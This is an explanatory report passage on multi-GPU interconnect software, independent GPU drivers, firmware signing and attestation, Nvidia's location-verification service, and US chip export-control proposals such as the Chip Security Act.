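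The links must be configured before they can run. NVIDIA (2019) describes the software that does this in its guide to Fabric Manager, which the company has since extended to newer GPUs. Fabric Manager is a privileged background program that sets up the routes on each GPU, works with the GPU driver while the GPUs start, and watches the links for errors. On the first two generations of NVSwitch, it also helps train the links, which means getting both ends to agree on how to send signals. Later generations do this on their own.

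Up to the third generation of switches, Fabric Manager also fills in the routing tables, through an NVSwitch kernel driver. The fourth generation, used in B200 servers, shares a design with Nvidia's InfiniBand and Ethernet switches. A second program, NVLink Subnet Manager (NVLSM), which originated in InfiniBand networking, now writes the routing tables. The switches no longer appear to the computer as PCIe devices, so both programs reach them through a network chip on the GPU board.

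Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs need another layer of software, which NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* calls NMX. An administrator can use NMX to divide a rack into partitions, which are groups of GPUs that can communicate over NVLink only with each other.

Anyone who replaces Nvidia's kernel driver has to deal with these programs. According to Nvidia, Fabric Manager checks the version of the loaded driver when it starts and stops if the two are incompatible. Developers of another driver would have to make it pass this check and respond to Fabric Manager as Nvidia's driver does, or write a replacement for Fabric Manager.

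No independent driver is publicly known to have brought up NVLink or NVSwitch on a current data-centre GPU. Nouveau supports Hopper and Blackwell chips through the GSP, and PenguinPulse's *Nova Open-Source Driver Nears Hopper/Blackwell GPU Enablement* (2026) reported in June that Nova's patches for them were in their twelfth version. But this work is about starting a single GPU. The features that the Nouveau project lists as working include OpenGL, Vulkan, video decoding and control of clock speeds, none of which involves a second GPU.

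nvdriver has come closest, with its NCCL test on eight older V100s. The reports do not specify whether the data travelled over NVLink, and NCCL also works over PCIe, so a passed test does not settle the question.

AMD's data-centre GPUs connect directly to each other through Infinity Fabric. The open amdgpu driver contains the CPU-side code that sets up these links. tinygrad's AM driver now covers the MI300 series, but the project's description of AM mentions only transfers between cards and main memory or other cards, and doesn't name the link used.

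### NCCL, RCCL and MSCCL++

Programs usually move data between GPUs by calling a library of collective operations, which is NCCL on Nvidia GPUs and RCCL on AMD GPUs. Unlike cuBLAS, both are open source, so anyone can change them, although NCCL still calls the closed CUDA driver.

*MSCCL++* (2025) describes an open library that grew out of MSCCL, an earlier Microsoft project. Like NCCL, the library offers finished operations such as all-reduce, but it also gives developers the smaller steps for building such operations, for example a write into another GPU's memory that does not wait for the receiver. Developers describe an algorithm for all the GPUs at once in a small dedicated language, and can overlap computation with the transfers.

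On A100, H100 and MI300X GPUs, operations written this way were on average 1.99 times as fast as NCCL's and 2.08 times as fast as RCCL's. Whole programs gained less. Two popular programs for running language models generated text 1.11 and 1.31 times as fast with MSCCL++ as with NCCL. The developers tuned these algorithms for running models, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform on the large all-reduces in training.

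AMD has since made MSCCL++ the default for some operations in RCCL, its own communication library, on its current and upcoming GPUs. This is better evidence of MSCCL++'s quality than the benchmarks, because AMD has to support the code for its customers. MSCCL++ replaces only the communication library, so on Nvidia GPUs it still depends on CUDA and Nvidia's drivers.

### Between machines: network cards and UCCL

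Data leaves a machine through a network card. Fast clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the card reads and writes memory without the CPU handling each packet. Nvidia's GPUDirect RDMA lets the card read and write GPU memory directly, so the data does not pass through main memory. Nvidia provides this through an interface called PeerDirect, which the open kernel module `nvidia-peermem.ko` connects to the GPU driver. Linux also has a general mechanism, DMA-BUF, that lets one driver share a buffer with another.

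Zhou, Chen and colleagues describe how an all-reduce uses these parts:

1. The program calls the collective library, which launches a GPU kernel on each GPU.
2. The sender's CPU tells the network card to write the data, piece by piece, into the receiver's GPU memory.
3. The receiver's CPU keeps checking a flag that shows when a piece has arrived.
4. The GPU kernel adds the piece to the receiver's own gradients.

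Most of the trouble arises in the second step. An ordinary RDMA connection follows one path through the network, so two large transfers can end up on the same cable while other cables sit idle. The rules for slowing down, resending lost data and choosing a path are built into the network card and are hard for users to change. *UCCL-Tran* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Meta and DeepSeek switched off the cards' congestion control because it worked poorly for their workloads.

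UCCL-Tran, part of the open UCCL project, moves these rules into software on the CPU. It plugs in beneath NCCL or RCCL, so programs that use those libraries don't have to change. It uses a mode in which the network card delivers data without its own checks, spreads each transfer over 256 paths, and prefers paths with short measured delays. Because the network card still moves the data, one CPU core can handle 400 Gb/s in one direction.

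The paper's headline speedup of up to 4.5 times was measured on six servers with eight H100s each, for an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other. It compares UCCL-Tran with NCCL using 16 connections per pair of GPUs. Against NCCL with four connections, the largest speedup was 1.79 times. For all-reduce, the largest speedup was 1.24 times against 16 connections and 2.32 times against four. Anyone who has already tuned NCCL for the operation they use most can therefore expect a speedup much smaller than 4.5 times.

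UCCL-Tran's gains also depend on the network layout. On two servers in one rack, where transfers had no reason to collide, it matched Nvidia's network card, except on the largest all-reduces, where it was up to 4% slower. On four servers of MI300X GPUs with a network built to avoid collisions, it made all-reduce no faster but improved all-to-all by up to 1.78 times. Training a model of 16 billion parameters on those servers became 6.2 to 7.5% faster but used 16 extra CPU cores per server, a good trade because GPU servers usually have idle cores. The largest test had 48 GPUs, and a cluster of thousands may behave differently.

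Software on the CPU can also handle packet loss better than RDMA hardware. When Zhou and colleagues dropped one packet in 4,096, UCCL-Tran slowed by about 1%. They cite an earlier paper in which RDMA hardware slowed by 26 to 42% at similar loss rates, though on different equipment.

OpenAI took a slower route to the same goal. It worked for two years with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia on MRC, a protocol that spreads a single transfer over hundreds of paths and avoids failed links within microseconds. MRC is built into the newest 800 Gb/s network cards. University groups have to work around existing hardware because, unlike OpenAI, they are not large enough customers to get chip makers to change it.

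### Smaller open network stacks

Several projects skip the collective library and control the network card through libibverbs, the open library for RDMA. PyTorch's *rdma4py* (2026) does this from Python, and moved 48.55 GB/s between GPUs, close to the 50 GB/s limit of a 400 Gb/s link. On EFA, Amazon's own type of network card, it reached 48.88 GB/s. The CPU has little to do during a large transfer, so using a slow language barely reduces the speed. This is encouraging for tinygrad, whose runtime is also in Python.

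*fabric-lib* offers one interface for Nvidia's and Amazon's network cards. Its developers use it in production to copy new weights to the machines that run a model, and report that this takes 1.3 seconds for a model with a trillion parameters. Copying is simpler than an all-reduce because no GPU has to add anything.

These libraries still depend on the GPU vendor's kernel driver, which has to give the network card access to GPU memory. They can also depend on the vendor's other software. cppcheatsheet's *Building NVSHMEM from Scratch* rebuilds NVSHMEM, Nvidia's library that lets GPU kernels start network transfers themselves, but the new version still uses CUDA to share GPU memory between processes.

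At the hobbyist end, Hellas' *thunderbolt-ibverbs* presents a Linux kernel module and a small library that make an ordinary USB4 cable behave like InfiniBand. Two AMD mini-PCs exchanged about 48 Gb/s, or 6 GB/s, in each direction. By the formula, adding up 16 GB of gradients between them would take 2.7 seconds, fast enough for small experiments. Coding models wrote all the code, and the project's author warns that it probably contains mistakes and offers it only for research.

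### tinygrad's transfers over PCIe

An all-reduce needs only copies, additions and a way to wait for both. Because tinygrad's command queues provide all three, it can exchange gradients without NCCL or RCCL. In 2024 one of its developers reported about 28 GB/s for copies between two AMD cards, close to the limit of PCIe 4.

*Two AMD 7900XTX GPUs in a Tinygrad-Based Training Workstation* (2025) describes one user's computer, on which tinygrad, using the amdgpu driver, ran with one card but failed with two. The user's build of Linux lacked the option that allows transfers between AMD cards. With the option switched on, an example that trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits ran twice as fast on two cards as on one. This shows that the transfers work, but the network is so small that the test put little load on the links. The cards also shared the motherboard's PCIe lanes, so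 each had only half its normal bandwidth.

tinygrad's *the new tinybox*, the order page for tiny corp's computers, lists a PCIe 4 platform, so four of its cards would need about 0.75 seconds to add up 16 GB of gradients. This is adequate for a model that fits on each card, and slow for one that the cards have to share. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of tinygrad exchanging data between machines.

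### The restriction on GeForce cards

Cybernews reports a complaint by nvdriver's founder that Nvidia's driver does not let consumer GeForce cards exchange data directly over PCIe. Recent GeForce cards also lack NVLink. People can still train on several of them because NCCL copies the data through the computer's main memory instead.

How much going through main memory slows the transfers depends on the number of cards. Eight cards that each send 32 GB/s would write 256 GB/s into main memory and read as much back, 512 GB/s in total. A server processor with 12 channels of DDR5-4800 memory can manage about 460 GB/s at best, and it needs some of that for other work. If the software also waits for each piece to reach main memory before sending it on, the all-reduce takes about 1.75 seconds instead of 0.88. With two cards in a desktop computer, the loss in bandwidth is much smaller, but going through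 main memory still delays every transfer. The delay matters most when the cards share one model and exchange data many times per step.

Community drivers, including nvdriver, claim to lift this limit, but buyers of GeForce cards have little evidence to go on.

### What holds independent projects back

| Part | Source code | Independent work | Vendor software it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink and NVSwitch | Driver code partly open, firmware closed | None known on current GPUs | – |
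| Fabric Manager and NVLSM | Closed | None known | – |
| NCCL and RCCL | Open | MSCCL++; UCCL-Tran for the network part | CUDA or ROCm, firmware |
| GPU to network card | Kernel modules open, firmware closed | rdma4py, fabric-lib | GPU's kernel driver, network card's firmware |
| GPU to GPU over PCIe | Open on AMD | tinygrad | Firmware |

Outsiders have written collective libraries that beat the vendors' in many tests, so code is no longer the main obstacle there. Network cards are harder because their firmware is closed, but UCCL-Tran shows that developers can avoid the firmware's worst behavior without replacing it.

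The biggest obstacle to using NVLink is the lack of documentation. Nvidia's open kernel modules contain code for the GPU's side of the links, and the GSP already accepts requests for memory and queues from nouveau, so it might also accept requests to set up links, though nobody has shown that it does. The switches are harder, because the programs that fill their routing tables are closed and Nvidia does not publish how they do it. Developers could record what these programs send, as Asahi's developers did with macOS. The newest switches share parts with InfiniBand, which has open management tools, so outsiders might not have to start from nothing.

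An easier option for someone who only wants to avoid CUDA is to keep Nvidia's kernel driver and Fabric Manager, which set up the links, and replace only the software above them. tinygrad's Nvidia runtime works this way in principle. But tinygrad lists only Ampere and Ada GPUs for it, and Ada GPUs have no NVLink, so few cards can be used to try this.

Cost is also an obstacle, since most people who write drivers in their spare time cannot afford a server with eight B200s. Even Zhou and colleagues, who include researchers at several universities and companies, could not finish one of their experiments before their paper went to print, because they no longer had access to the machines they had rented.

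## What vendor firmware still enforces under an independent driver

Independent drivers such as Nova and tinygrad's AM still load the vendor's signed firmware, so any limit that firmware enforces applies to them too. Governments care about this because the US Congress may soon require a location check on exported AI chips, and Nvidia has already announced one for some customers.

### How a GPU checks its firmware

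A digital signature lets a chip recognise code from its maker. The maker signs each firmware file with a secret private key and builds the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, into every chip. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can create one.

RSA, a common signature method, does this with remainders. In a toy example, the public key is the numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The maker condenses the firmware file into a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash is 4, the maker divides 4⁷ by 33 and ships the remainder, 16, with the file as its signature. The chip divides 16³ by 33, gets a remainder of 4, and compares this with the hash of the file it received. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the two don't match. An attacker could work out the private key here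 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

Engineers call the whole start-up procedure a chain of trust, because each stage checks the next:

1. In the factory, the maker burns the fingerprint of its public key into fuses, which nobody can restore afterwards, and puts a small program into read-only memory.
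2. When the GPU powers up, a security processor on the chip runs that program.
3. The driver supplies signed start-up code. The security processor checks the signature and runs the code only if it is valid.
4. The start-up code checks the main firmware in the same way and starts the processors that run it.

The details vary by maker and generation. On AMD GPUs, the security processor is the Platform Security Processor (PSP).

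An independent driver takes part in the third step, so it can choose which signed file the GPU receives. If Nvidia added a new restriction in a firmware update, the driver could keep loading the previous version. A maker can prevent this by burning another fuse with each security update, so that the chip rejects older files. On a new generation of GPUs, the maker can put the restriction into the first firmware version, so no unrestricted file would exist.

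### What the firmware controls and what the silicon fixes

| Function | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks and power | GSP and separate power-management firmware | System Management Unit |
| Memory protection | Start-up code keeps the GSP's program in a region that the CPU cannot write to | PSP keeps loaded firmware in a protected region |
| Access to the processors | GSP handles the driver's requests for memory and queues | MEC reads the queues; MES assigns them unless the driver bypasses it |
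| Speed limits | Limits on power and, on some GeForce cards, on AI arithmetic | Limits on power and clocks |
| Attestation | GPU signs a report about its identity and firmware | AMD advertises integrity checks on its MI350 series |

The memory protection in the table mainly keeps the host computer from changing the firmware after the GPU has checked it. Protection between two ordinary programs still depends largely on the driver, so AM could drop it.

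Some restrictions are in the hardware, so no driver or firmware can remove them. The RTX 4090's chip has 144 processors, but Nvidia switches off 16 of them before selling the card. Turing's tensor cores cannot multiply bfloat16 numbers, and Ada GPUs have no NVLink connections.

Nvidia has tried once to limit a particular kind of computation. In 2021 it sold GeForce cards that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia said the driver, chip and firmware checked one another to protect the limit. It then accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on the first of these cards, and mining programs later restored full speed on the others. Mining is one of the easiest workloads to recognise, because every miner runs the same published algorithm. Language model training would be much harder for firmware to recognise.

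Limits that do not depend on the workload are easier to design, but they can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that in 2026 hobbyists removed a firmware-protected limit on AI arithmetic from three GeForce generations, and that their work did not cover Hopper or Blackwell.

### Sorting the checks by layer

The table lists existing and proposed checks, from contractual checks down to those in the firmware, and ends with physical inspection.

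| Check | Where it acts | State in December 2026 | After someone replaces the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms, such as the clause against translating CUDA output | Contract | In force | Still bind anyone who accepted them, but stop no program |
| Driver rules, such as the reported block on direct transfers between GeForce cards | Kernel driver | In use | Disappear |
| Monitoring software, such as Fleet Intelligence | Program on the host computer | Optional, with a requirement announced for some cloud providers | Probably stops reporting |
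| Attestation | Chip's own key and firmware | Available on recent data-centre GPUs | Driver can leave it out but cannot forge it |
| Speed and power limits | Firmware | In use | Remain |
| Operating licence for each chip | Firmware | Proposed | Would remain |
| Inspections | Data centre | In use | Remain |

The last column covers projects that replace the kernel driver. If a project replaces only the layers above it, the kernel driver's rules still apply, and monitoring software could keep working because it could still reach the GPU in the usual way.

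### Attestation and missing reports

In attestation, the GPU signs data itself, whereas in the chain of trust it checks Nvidia's signatures. The GPU has its own private key, which software on the CPU cannot read, and Nvidia issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine GPU. When software requests a report, the GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs the result.

NVIDIA's introduction to its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, explains how the company checks these reports. A program on the server collects the signed measurements and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service. That service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates with each build of the vBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks. In such schemes, the checking server normally sends a fresh random number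 for the GPU to sign along with the measurements, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

A driver that never requests a report from the GPU produces none, and it cannot forge one because it does not have the key. If Nvidia expects a daily report from a GPU and receives none, it knows that something has changed, but not what.

This works only for someone who keeps a list of the GPUs that should report, because a card that never joined the service also sends nothing. Missing reports also have innocent causes, such as a failed network link, a server in storage or a customer who has installed a different driver. A missing report is therefore a reason to ask questions or send an inspector, but it is not enough on its own to justify a penalty.

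A passed check would not rule out an independent driver. The reference values come from vBIOS builds, so a GPU that runs Nvidia's unmodified firmware might pass regardless of which driver loaded the firmware. No one seems to have published a test of this.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for companies that run many GPUs, and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an agent, a small program with public source code, on each server. *Маячок в видеокарте?* (Antipov, 2026) lists temperature, power consumption, load, memory state, driver versions and network interfaces among the data the agent sends. According to Nvidia, the agent collects only data about the machine and makes no changes to it. Anyone can check this by reading the source code or writing a sample of the output to a local file.

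The service covers the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The lack of attestation on Hopper seems to be a limit of the service, since the chip can sign attestation reports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration of identity checks on the H100, a Hopper GPU.

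On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as covering some overseas providers, whose chips the US Commerce Department could then audit for identity and location. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it has not published how many of the GPUs it has sold could run the tool, so the share covered is unknown.

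Nvidia's announcement gives no start date, no list of chips and no consequence for a provider that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Antipov adds that Nvidia has not said when GPUs it sold earlier must join, and has announced nothing for owners of GeForce cards. Commercial pressure may work without formal penalties. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware reseller with customers in Malaysia, says his company would install the tool if that helped it get approval for GPUs. The Commerce Department had just introduced licence requirements for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

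#### Estimating a chip's location

Nvidia has not disclosed exactly how it determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a combination of server data and communication delays. The method based on delays uses a server at a known place, which sends the GPU a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

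```
maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light / 2
```

A reply that takes 2 milliseconds proves that the GPU is within 300 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could not receive a reply from Shanghai in less than 25 milliseconds. The GPU's owner can delay the reply, making the GPU look farther away, but cannot speed it up.

The distance limit is loose in practice, because data takes indirect routes and the GPU needs time to sign. An extra fifth of a millisecond adds about 30 km to the limit. Voltgrid News, citing another outlet, reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. Voltgrid News also warns that well-resourced adversaries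 could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. They can't shorten the delay, so they would need the chip's key or some other way to answer as that chip.

A GPU's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent time on a GPU in Malaysia without moving the chip, and every location check would still pass. The Commerce Department's November rules address such rentals separately.

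#### A case from Malaysia

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, identified Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai as machines it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. If the customer had enrolled them in Fleet Intelligence and they had kept reporting, the delay and the network data would have pointed to China. A smuggler would more likely have wiped the servers first, and Nvidia would have seen a group of GPUs stop reporting, perhaps months before anyone found them. If the buyer had never installed the agent, Nvidia would have received no data from Fleet Intelligence.

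The newspaper quotes TechCrunch as saying that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and cannot identify smuggled stock on its own. The claim about smuggled stock fits the limits above, but Nvidia describes the agent as streaming data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, which conflicts with the quoted statement. TechCrunch may mean that the data belong to the customer's account and Nvidia's compliance staff do not receive them automatically, but Nvidia's technical description is the better source for where the data go.

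#### What it means for independent drivers

The agent uses DCGM, Nvidia's tool for managing data-centre GPUs, which normally works through Nvidia's own driver. A cloud provider that must run Fleet Intelligence would therefore probably have to keep that driver or get the necessary functions added to another one. It could still use tinygrad's runtime or its own GPU kernels above the kernel driver. The requirement does not mention independent kernel drivers, but it may discourage their use in rented data centres more than any technical barrier does.

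#### Nvidia's statement on kill switches

NVIDIA says in its announcement of the optional service that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Outsiders can confirm part of this, because the public agent only reads data and has no command to switch off a GPU, but they would need the firmware's source code to confirm the rest.

Nvidia's statement also applies only to its GPUs as they were at the time. Each GPU has a key that can prove its identity, and Nvidia can sign new firmware at any time, so it could add a simple licence check to current chips without new hardware. Nothing public suggests that Nvidia has done so.

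### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden countries. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

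*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The options include regular inspections and timed signals. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to choose among them, compared with 180 days in the original bill. A check in an agent program would depend on the operator's cooperation, while signed replies from the chip would be much harder to fake under any driver. The Act's effect on independent stacks therefore depends on which mechanism the department chooses.

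Rehman, who stresses having no legal experience, objects that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise visits. An operator who knows the date can move smuggled chips out of the building or bring missing ones back. The objection is fair if inspections are the only check, but it applies much less if the department combines them with daily attestation.

Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026, but it was close. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the Act's supporters needed. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the administration could press for changes.

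### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Act would help the government find a diverted chip but would not let anyone turn it off. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter proposal in 2027. It would require operators of advanced chips to have a licence, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online.

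Foster has not published a design. A simple version could work like this:

1. A regulator signs a short file that contains the identity of one chip and an expiry date.
2. The driver passes the file to the GPU at start-up.
3. The firmware checks the signature with a public key it already has, and checks that the identity matches its own.
4. The firmware creates command queues only while the licence is valid.

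An independent driver could deliver the file but could not alter it or skip the check. The firmware would only have to check that the licence is valid, without recognising the workload.

An expiry date is harder to enforce, because a GPU that gets the date from its host computer would accept any date the owner chose. The firmware could instead count the GPU's hours of operation and stop after a licensed number. This works only if the owner cannot reset the counter. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, proposed a firmware design of this general kind in 2024. It needs signature checks, protection against loading older firmware, and a small protected memory for the count. Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access could still attack the chip, but argued that repeating this on thousands of chips would be difficult.

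### The dispute over checks in firmware

Supporters first point to the scale of smuggling. According to Transformer, a Financial Times investigation found that a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips reached China within three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that shell companies legally import chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on, in quantities from a handful to 10,000. The Commerce Department's enforcement bureau has few staff, and the shell companies disappear. A signed reply from each chip would let the bureau check thousands of GPUs without visiting them.

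Supporters also argue that the cost is small. Petrie told Transformer that the necessary key is already in the chips. IAPS estimated that a firmware update would cost less than a million dollars and that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Petrie's employer funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.

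The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is better evidence against the association's claim, because a company is unlikely to require a tool that cannot estimate location at all. The industry's doubts about operating licences are still reasonable, because nobody has tried such licences on a large fleet of GPUs.

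The security objection is much stronger against licences than against location checks. If a location server fails, the regulator misses some reports, but the GPUs keep working. If a licensing server fails, or the firmware contains a bug, every affected GPU could stop at once, including those in hospitals and research institutes. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences to smugglers, and anyone who blocked new licences could shut down a competitor's data centre or another country's. Nvidia argues against kill switches, though Transformer notes that location checks can work without them. Longer licences would give operators more time to fix a fault, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

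Other critics call such checks fragile. The GeForce limit was defeated even though signed firmware protected it, and a smuggler has more money and a stronger motive than a hobbyist. But a hobbyist can accept the risk of ruining one card, while a company with 10,000 smuggled GPUs needs a method that works reliably on all of them. The protection on current data-centre GPUs may be better, since nobody is publicly known to have defeated it in the same way. That evidence is encouraging but covers only a few years, and attackers would have a much stronger reason to try once their data centres could not run without a licence.

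Another objection is that tracking could drive foreign buyers away from American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the Act with the satellite export controls he voted for in 1998, which led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a serious precedent, but Huawei's growth inside China is weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would respond to tracking. In September 2025, Transformer judged that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale. But Chinese officials had already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, so tracking could make a foreign government suspicious whatever the firmware does.

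Open firmware could reduce this suspicion. If Nvidia published the source of its licence-checking code and let outsiders confirm that the signed file came from that source, a foreign buyer could verify that the GPU reports its identity and does nothing else. Owners still could not change the code, so the check would remain in place under any driver. Neither the Act nor Foster's plan, as he has described it so far, requires Nvidia to open its code in this way.

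## Whether an independent stack could carry a large training run

How much a firmware check matters depends partly on whether anyone could train a large model without the vendor's other software. Developers have replaced almost every layer above the firmware on one GPU or another, but nearly always on a single card or server. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs running for weeks or months.

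### What a long run demands

Hardware in a large cluster fails often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and errors in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72. The GSP caused 17, and an independent driver for Nvidia GPUs would run the same GSP firmware.

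If a job saves its progress every 30 minutes and fails every three hours, each failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. If finding the fault and restarting takes another 10 minutes, the job loses 25 minutes in every 180, or 14%. A driver can reduce that loss by quickly detecting that a GPU has stopped, identifying it among thousands and restarting it without a person's help. The whole-card reset in tinygrad's AM driver is good enough for a job that has already stopped, as long as the reset works.

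Wrong answers are harder to deal with than crashes. If a fault flips the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the training program soon detects the error. If the fault flips a bit in the fraction, 0.5 might become 0.625, which looks like any other gradient. The next all-reduce adds the wrong number into every GPU's copy of the model. Meta traced six of its interruptions to such silent corruption, and other cases may have gone unnoticed.

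The usual test for a faulty chip is to repeat the calculation on another GPU and compare the results. On an independent stack, a mismatch could also come from the software. A wrong stall count or a rounding mistake like Meganeura's produces no error message either. Engineers on the vendor stack can usually suspect the chip first, because thousands of other customers run the same kernels every day.

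Operators also need a continuous record of temperatures, memory errors and failing links so that they can remove a weak GPU before it stops the job. Vendors sell this as part of the platform. In the statements accompanying MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), Nvidia credits a reliability engine in its GPUs, and Cisco describes network switches that isolate failed links and route around them. Nvidia's and AMD's monitoring tools normally rely on the vendor's kernel driver for data, so anyone who replaces that driver also has to supply the monitoring.

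All of this work starts again with each GPU generation. NVK needed about six months to catch up with Blackwell, and it still has no equivalent of NCCL. A company that waits a year for an independent stack to support its new GPUs loses a large part of the GPUs' useful life.

### tiny corp's MLPerf entries

The best public evidence of training on an independent stack comes from the MLPerf benchmarks. MLCommons, the industry group that runs them, requires each entry to train a model to a set quality, and submitters review one another's results. An entry therefore shows how fast the software is and that it computes correctly, at least for the length of the test.

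tiny corp has taken part since 2024. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* lists it among the 17 organisations in the round of November 2024, most of them server makers, cloud providers and chip companies. For v6.0, in June 2026, it trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single server with MI350-series GPUs, according to its statement to MLCommons. The company used a mix of 8-bit floating-point numbers, which save memory and time, and bfloat16, which is more stable. It also used its own driver in place of AMD's kernel driver, and reported that this made training faster because it reduced overhead. It gave no figure for the gain.

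*Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) explains that AMD led the development of this benchmark as a more accessible version of the one for Llama 3.1 405B. This benchmark suits a small company because one server is enough to run it.

tiny corp's statement gives no training time, but other entries show what it would have to match. What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an investors' analysis of the published results, puts the best time for eight MI355X GPUs at 86.8 minutes. The MI355X is the faster sibling of the MI350X. On a different benchmark in the next round, it was about 20% ahead, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. If the same ratio holds here, an entry on eight MI350X GPUs would need about 104 minutes to equal AMD's software. AMD's partners, who use AMD's software, came within 6% of AMD's own results.

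| Entry | Round | Accelerators | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny corp | v6.0 | One server of MI350-series GPUs | tinygrad with its own driver |
| Oracle with AMD | v6.0 | 512 MI300X | AMD's |
| CoreWeave | v6.0 | 8,192 GB300 | Nvidia's |
| Google | v6.1 | 8,192 TPUs | Google's |
| Nvidia | v6.1 | 10,240 GB300 | Nvidia's |

Single-server entries are common. MLCommons (2026) counted 95 different systems in v6.0, and 40% of them had only one server. AMD's own stack has also been entered at a much smaller scale than Nvidia's, so independence doesn't explain the whole gap. The largest entry on AMD GPUs in v6.1 used 128 of them, so no tinygrad entry on AMD hardware in that round used more.

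Even the big entries are too short to show much about endurance. CoreWeave's run on 8,192 GPUs finished in 2.02 minutes. Running eight GPUs for 86.8 minutes uses about 12 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek's final training run for its V3 model used 2.8 million, about 240,000 times as many. tiny corp has shown that an independent stack can train a language model correctly for an hour or two, but nobody has published evidence that one can do it for two months.

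tiny corp's 2025 contract with AMD had a more ambitious goal. Hotz wrote at the end of that year that the goal was an MLPerf entry for Llama 3.1 405B on MI350X machines. That model is about fifty times larger and does not fit in one server during ordinary training. Its weights and gradients take 810 GB each at two bytes per number. The optimizer, which decides how far to move each weight, usually keeps two more 32-bit numbers per weight, or 3,240 GB. The total is 4,860 GB, and a server's eight MI350X GPUs have 2,304 GB of memory. tinygrad would therefore need fast, reliable transfers between servers. What The Chip Happened found no entry for this model on AMD GPUs in v6.0, from AMD or anyone else.

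### DeepSeek replaced parts of the stack and kept the rest

Large developers have instead replaced only the parts of the vendor's software that slow them down. The best-known case is DeepSeek, which trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, an export version of the H100 with slower NVLink connections, and described the work in a December 2024 technical report.

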